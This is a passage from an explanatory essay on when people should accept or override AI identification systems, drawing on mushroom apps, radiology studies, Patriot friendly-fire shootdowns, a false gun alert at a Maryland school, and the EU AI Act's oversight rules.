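The conclusion still allows a tool to call a mushroom poisonous, since a mistaken warning only wastes a meal. It also allows a list of possible species for people who want to learn, as long as the list includes the dangerous ones. But it must rule out giving a single name, such as "shaggy ink cap", because someone planning to eat the mushroom will take the name to mean it is safe.

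If a tool warns about poisonous mushrooms and gives no answer for the rest, users may take the lack of an answer as clearance. Suppose one mushroom in three is poisonous, and the tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the edible ones. Of 1,000 mushrooms, it would give no answer for 600 edible and 33 poisonous ones, so about one in 19 of the mushrooms without a warning would be poisonous. Whenever the tool gives no answer, it has to display a message that it has not cleared the mushroom and never clears any.

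The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, because people who get no answer may turn to a worse tool. Suppose 1,000 people each have a poisonous mushroom and will eat it if a tool calls it edible. If the tool calls 12% of the mushrooms edible, 120 people will be poisoned. If it gives no answer, some people will try another tool. Quesma found that Qwen3.8 27B, a small model, called over a third of poisonous mushrooms edible. If the second tool is wrong 36% of the time, giving no answer does more harm than answering only if more than a third of the users switch to it. This assumes that the others throw their mushrooms away, which is optimistic, because most of the poisoned French pickers whose habits were known had not checked their mushrooms at all.

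So the objection could be right about a very good tool with very determined users. A company could find out by asking people what they did after a refusal. It could also discourage them from switching to a worse tool by explaining why the photograph isn't enough and where to find an expert. If the better tool is still wrong about one poisonous mushroom in eight, there is reason to apply the rule to the worse tools as well.

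Doctors may still need an answer, because their patient has already eaten the mushroom and a name might help them choose a treatment in time. This is a good reason to let tools suggest poisonous species to a poison centre, where even a coarse answer such as "possibly a mushroom with amatoxins" may be enough to act on. It does not justify labelling a mushroom "edible", since a reassuring name could keep a patient at home during the false recovery that follows amatoxin poisoning. The tool should direct anyone who has eaten a doubtful mushroom to call a poison centre at once and keep the leftovers for an expert.

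The argument therefore holds today for apps and chatbots that work from a few photographs. It would no longer hold for a tool that could examine the whole specimen, or read its DNA, and had a long enough record to show how rarely it was wrong.

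## When a person should override the system

Once a system has named a mushroom or flagged a gun, the person who receives the answer can still act against it. There is a serious argument that people should hardly ever do so:

1. The system is right more often than the person.
2. Its answer already takes in the evidence the person would use.
3. A person who weighs that evidence again counts it twice, and probably weighs it less well than the system did.
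4. The person will therefore make fewer mistakes by always following the system.

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a similar view of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz held that an authority is legitimate for people who would do what they have reason to do more reliably by following it than by deciding for themselves. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who has to base the ruling on the reasons each side already had. The ruling then replaces those reasons. Anyone who weighed them again alongside the ruling would count them twice and defeat the purpose of going to an arbitrator.

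Raz wrote mainly about people and institutions that give orders, though he thought much the same of experts who advise on what to believe. He left room for disobedience by distinguishing great mistakes from clear ones. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction but the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if it is off by less than one. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone redoes the whole sum. People can reject an authority's clear mistakes without redoing its work, so allowing this doesn't defeat the purpose of having an authority. A forager who finds a cup at the foot of a supposed jizong has seen a clear mistake.

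### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known exception in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction, because the formula had no input for broken legs.

Meehl's book reviewed about 20 comparisons of experts with simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. He was not defending intuition with the example of the broken leg, which justifies an override because it is easy to establish, nearly settles the question by itself and is missing from the formula's inputs. An impression that the professor is tired is much weaker evidence. His dislike of crowds is no reason to override if the formula already includes it.

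Suppose the formula is wrong on 10 evenings in 100, two of them because of broken legs. Someone who overrides it only for broken legs cuts the errors to eight. If they also override it on ten other evenings, on hunches no better than chance, they will correct about one error and add about nine, for a total of about 16. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override find too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones.

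In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had not used the history, which included laboratory results and the reason for the X-ray. Seeing the history brought the radiologists' assessments 4.0% closer to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

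So the radiologists could use some information that the AI's answer had not taken into account. The gain is small, perhaps because few histories contain anything as decisive as a broken leg. It may also be slightly overstated, since the five specialists had read the histories too, and doctors who share information tend to agree. Most of the conditions had no definitive test to show who was right.

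### Who should have the last word?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

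When people were better than the AI at a task, people and the AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

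Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are bad at the task have no sound basis for overriding the AI. This supports the argument from reliability for novices but counts against it for experts who still outperform their software.

The comparison slightly understates the combinations' relative performance, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so giving a person the last word probably lowers accuracy in more cases now. However, most of the experiments treated all errors alike, so they don't show whether people's overrides prevented the most harmful ones.

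Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their assessments on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved 18.3% closer to its estimates. Their assessments improved when the AI's estimate indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and got worse when the estimate was uncertain. Their assessments also improved when the radiologists had been unsure, and got worse when they had been confident that the patient was healthy.

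A statistical combination of each radiologist's opinion with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' opinions were therefore useful, but the radiologists combined them badly with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless doctors learn to do this better, most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate or to the AI alone. The AI was an older system trained on about 250,000 X-rays, so the best division of work may be different with a newer one.

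### Two opinions from the same picture

Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a forager judges from the shape of a mushroom's cap that the odds are 10 to 1 that it is jizong, and an app that has analysed the same cap gives the same odds. If the forager treats the two judgements as independent, multiplying them gives odds of 100 to 1, or a probability of 99.0%. That is just enough to justify eating the mushroom if poisoning is 100 times as bad as wasting it. But if the app used only the cap, the odds are still 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that the mushroom is something else.

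Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with this mistake fitted the radiologists' behaviour better than models without it. The mistake could explain why uncertain AI estimates did harm. A radiologist may have noticed a faint shadow and decided it was harmless. The AI's estimate then rises because of the same shadow, and the radiologist takes this as a new reason to worry. The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve on its own, which partly offset the first mistake.

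Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from November, worked out when a person with this habit would do better without the AI. In their model, H is the strength of the person's evidence, A is the strength of the AI's, t is the weight the person gives the AI, and s is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who ignores the overlap completely,

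accuracy = Φ[(H + tA) / √(2(H + t²A + 2tsA))]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the strength of the combined evidence into a chance of being right. Alone, the person's accuracy is Φ(√(H/2)). A weak enough AI makes the person less accurate whenever s is greater than 1 − t/2. With full trust (t = 1), that means whenever the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

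For a person who is right 76% of the time alone (H = 1) and an AI that is right 66% of the time alone (A = 1/3), the formula gives these results with full trust.

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | Accuracy if the person counts it twice | Accuracy if the person allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Half | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| All | 74.8% | 76.0% |

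Even in the worst row, double-counting lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, because it distorts confidence much more than it changes which answer is likelier. This small loss is reassuring for ordinary decisions, where people choose the likelier answer, but it is a misleading guide to irreversible acts. In the mushroom example, jizong was the best guess at both 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, but only the inflated odds of 100 to 1 would have led anyone to eat the mushroom.

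Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from 315 online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85%, while GPT-4o alone reached 88%. Those using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b reached 80%, about the same as that model alone. Newer models have long outperformed both.

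These workers' main fault was giving the AI only about 29% of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time, while a simulated rule that weighed both sides' confidence followed it 92% of the time and was right 2.6 percentage points more often. With Llama, the same rule did worse than the workers, probably because they could read Llama's answers and spot bad reasoning. The workers took some account of their overlap with the AI, which was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Overlap is likely to matter more in image recognition, where the person and the system often look at the same picture.

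### Stopping needs less evidence than going ahead

Suppose again that poisoning is 100 times as bad as wasting a mushroom, so a forager needs odds of at least 100 to 1 before eating. An app with trustworthy probabilities gives a 99.5% chance that the mushroom is edible, or odds of 199 to 1. A doubt that arises just twice as often with poisonous mushrooms as with edible ones, perhaps about an odd smell, is enough to bring the odds below 100 to 1.

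Suppose the app gives a mushroom a 5% chance of being edible, or odds of 1 to 19, and the forager wants to eat it anyway. To reach odds of 100 to 1 that it is edible, the forager needs evidence 1,900 times as common with edible mushrooms as with poisonous ones. No smell is that informative, and neither is most foragers' experience.

A person needs much weaker evidence to veto an irreversible act than to permit one, because wrongly going ahead does more harm than wrongly stopping. This holds even when the person is no wiser than the system. An argument based only on how often each is right leaves out this difference in harm. A forager who stops can still ask an expert and reconsider.

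For the same reason, an organisation can sensibly let any one member of staff stop an irreversible act but require independent confirmation before anyone goes ahead against a system's warning. However, giving more people a veto also means that more justified acts are stopped. If five reviewers each wrongly stop 5% of justified acts, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop about 23% of them (1 − 0.95^5). That is tolerable when the decision is whether to eat a wild mushroom, but it could be disastrous where people die because nobody acted.

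### When doing nothing also kills

A public defibrillator classifies the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and advises a shock if one could help. American Heart Association guidelines have estimated that, without CPR, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with each minute before the shock. A bystander who withholds an advised shock because of a vague doubt makes a choice that can't be undone and is probably wrong. The bystander would have a good reason to refuse if the patient were awake and talking. That fact is as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example, which justifies overriding a prediction that a man will go to the cinema.

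Stopping isn't always safer, so the lower standard for a veto applies only if holding off would do much less lasting harm than acting wrongly. When either choice could kill someone, as with the snakebite in an earlier section, the person has to compare the harms and probabilities on each side, and a veto needs its own evidence.

Air defence is harder, because the crew may have to decide before they can find out anything more. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe identification signal wasn't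 working. The battery lacked a direct data link to its headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to decide.

The crew could have held fire, but they had almost nothing to base that decision on. Their training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the crew could not have known that.

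On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody. If the system had made this error on one sortie in 10,000, it would have mistaken about four aircraft for missiles, compared with the nine real missiles engaged.

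The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between air-defence units. These problems seem at least as important, because an operator with a minute to decide and no other source of information can't tell when to refuse to fire, even with the authority to do so.

### A correct override that failed

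In Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers had enough time and information, and they made the right decision. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student who was waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a packet of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

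- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police department liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after school hours.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The reviewers overrode the system within two minutes, but seventeen minutes later police were at the school. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that four teenagers are now suing and allege that officers pointed guns at them, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

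According to The Banner, Maryland's education inspector general found that the principal had received the alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them from the police department.

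A principal who thinks a student may have a gun has good reason not to wait, since people could die in the meantime. But a call to the people responsible for checking the alert might have settled the matter, and the person who took the report at the police station could also have called them. By then the report described a person with a weapon rather than an unconfirmed camera image, so the responding officers had less reason to doubt it.

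The school district promised annual reminders and retraining. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages. Switching to the app seems more promising than the training. If the cancellation had replaced the image on the principal's screen, nobody would have needed to notice a second message. The police could also require the school safety office to confirm that an alert is still active before sending anyone, as long as this takes only seconds.

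Despite this case, human review seems to stop most false alarms. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Reviewers may catch the rest because a person can often see from the picture that there is no gun. The teenagers want a court to bar the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group representing them. Their claims are still allegations, but both procedures matter, because an override only works if it reaches everyone who might act on the original alert.

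### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for face recognition and medicine. Its Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

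An extra rule for systems that identify people at a distance bars anyone from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so it may not cover the police searches that have led to wrongful arrests.

The two-person check is also weaker if both people compare the same two photographs. If each would accept 30% of false matches, both would accept only 9% of them if their mistakes were independent, but nearly 30% if the same lookalikes fooled them both. Article 14's requirement that they check the match separately should stop one person from copying the other, but it doesn't require them to use different evidence, such as a record of where the identified person was at the time.

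None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

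Regulators will then have to decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily address this. An inspector can verify that a stop button exists, but finding out whether people press it at the right moments takes an experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on the companies that provide these systems, the law neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, radiologists whose hospital gives them too little time may rely too much on the system, even if the provider's instructions made them aware of the bias.

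### Does a right to override give false comfort?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people can't do what these policies require. They don't reliably notice a system's errors, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Promising human oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable and let its makers and the agency that bought it blame whoever was supposed to catch the mistake.

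Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to let the public review both before they adopt the system. That would put the burden of proof on the agency. Article 14, by contrast, requires that people be able to override a system but doesn't require evidence that they do it well.

Much of the evidence supports Green's diagnosis. When the AI is better at the task, people tend to make the results worse than the AI's alone, and automation-bias experiments show that warnings and training remove only some of the errors. But people do better when they can easily check the answer, as the reviewers in Baltimore County could, or when they are better at the task than the AI. Taking away their power to override would also leave nobody able to act on a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the system doesn't take into account.

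The two positions are compatible if the law requires both the power to override and proof that people use it well. An agency could mix cases with known answers, including some system errors, into its reviewers' ordinary work and count how many of the system's wrong answers they stop and how many right ones they reject. Before relying on the reviewers, it should also cancel a test alert and see whether anyone still calls the police. If reviewers catch hardly any errors, the agency should change the system or stop using it, since telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

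### Questions to ask about one identification

Suppose software analyses a mammogram and gives a 90% probability that a lump is cancer, and a surgeon is considering removing the breast. The probabilities in this example are invented. The same questions apply to other identifications.

1. What would acting make irreversible, and what would waiting? The surgeon can't undo the operation. Waiting a week for another test probably does little harm, but sending the patient home for good could let a cancer spread. Neither operating nor discharging her is a safe default.
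2. What could the system not see? It had only the image. The patient mentions that she injured that spot last year, and an injury can leave dead fatty tissue that looks like cancer on a mammogram. If such injuries are ten times as common with harmless lumps as with cancers, the odds of cancer fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 10, or 47%.
3. Does anyone's agreement add new evidence? A radiologist who looks at the same image and also gives odds of 9 to 1 may add very little. Multiplying the two opinions would give 81 to 1, and the surgeon might operate on the strength of a single shadow.
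4. Which independent test is available? A biopsy examines the cells, so whatever made the shadow look like cancer need not mislead it. Suppose it finds 95% of cancers and wrongly reports cancer in 0.5% of harmless lumps. A positive result would raise the probability from 47% to 99.4%, and a negative one would lower it to about 4%.
5. What will each result lead to? The surgeon should decide this before the result arrives. A positive biopsy would justify treatment. A 4% chance of cancer is too low for removing a breast but too high for sending the patient home without further checks, so a negative biopsy should lead to another scan or a second biopsy.

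If there is no time for an independent test, the person has to decide based on the harms in the first question. A forager with no expert to ask should throw the mushroom away, even if the app is probably right that it is edible. A bystander whose defibrillator advises a shock should give it, unless the patient is awake.
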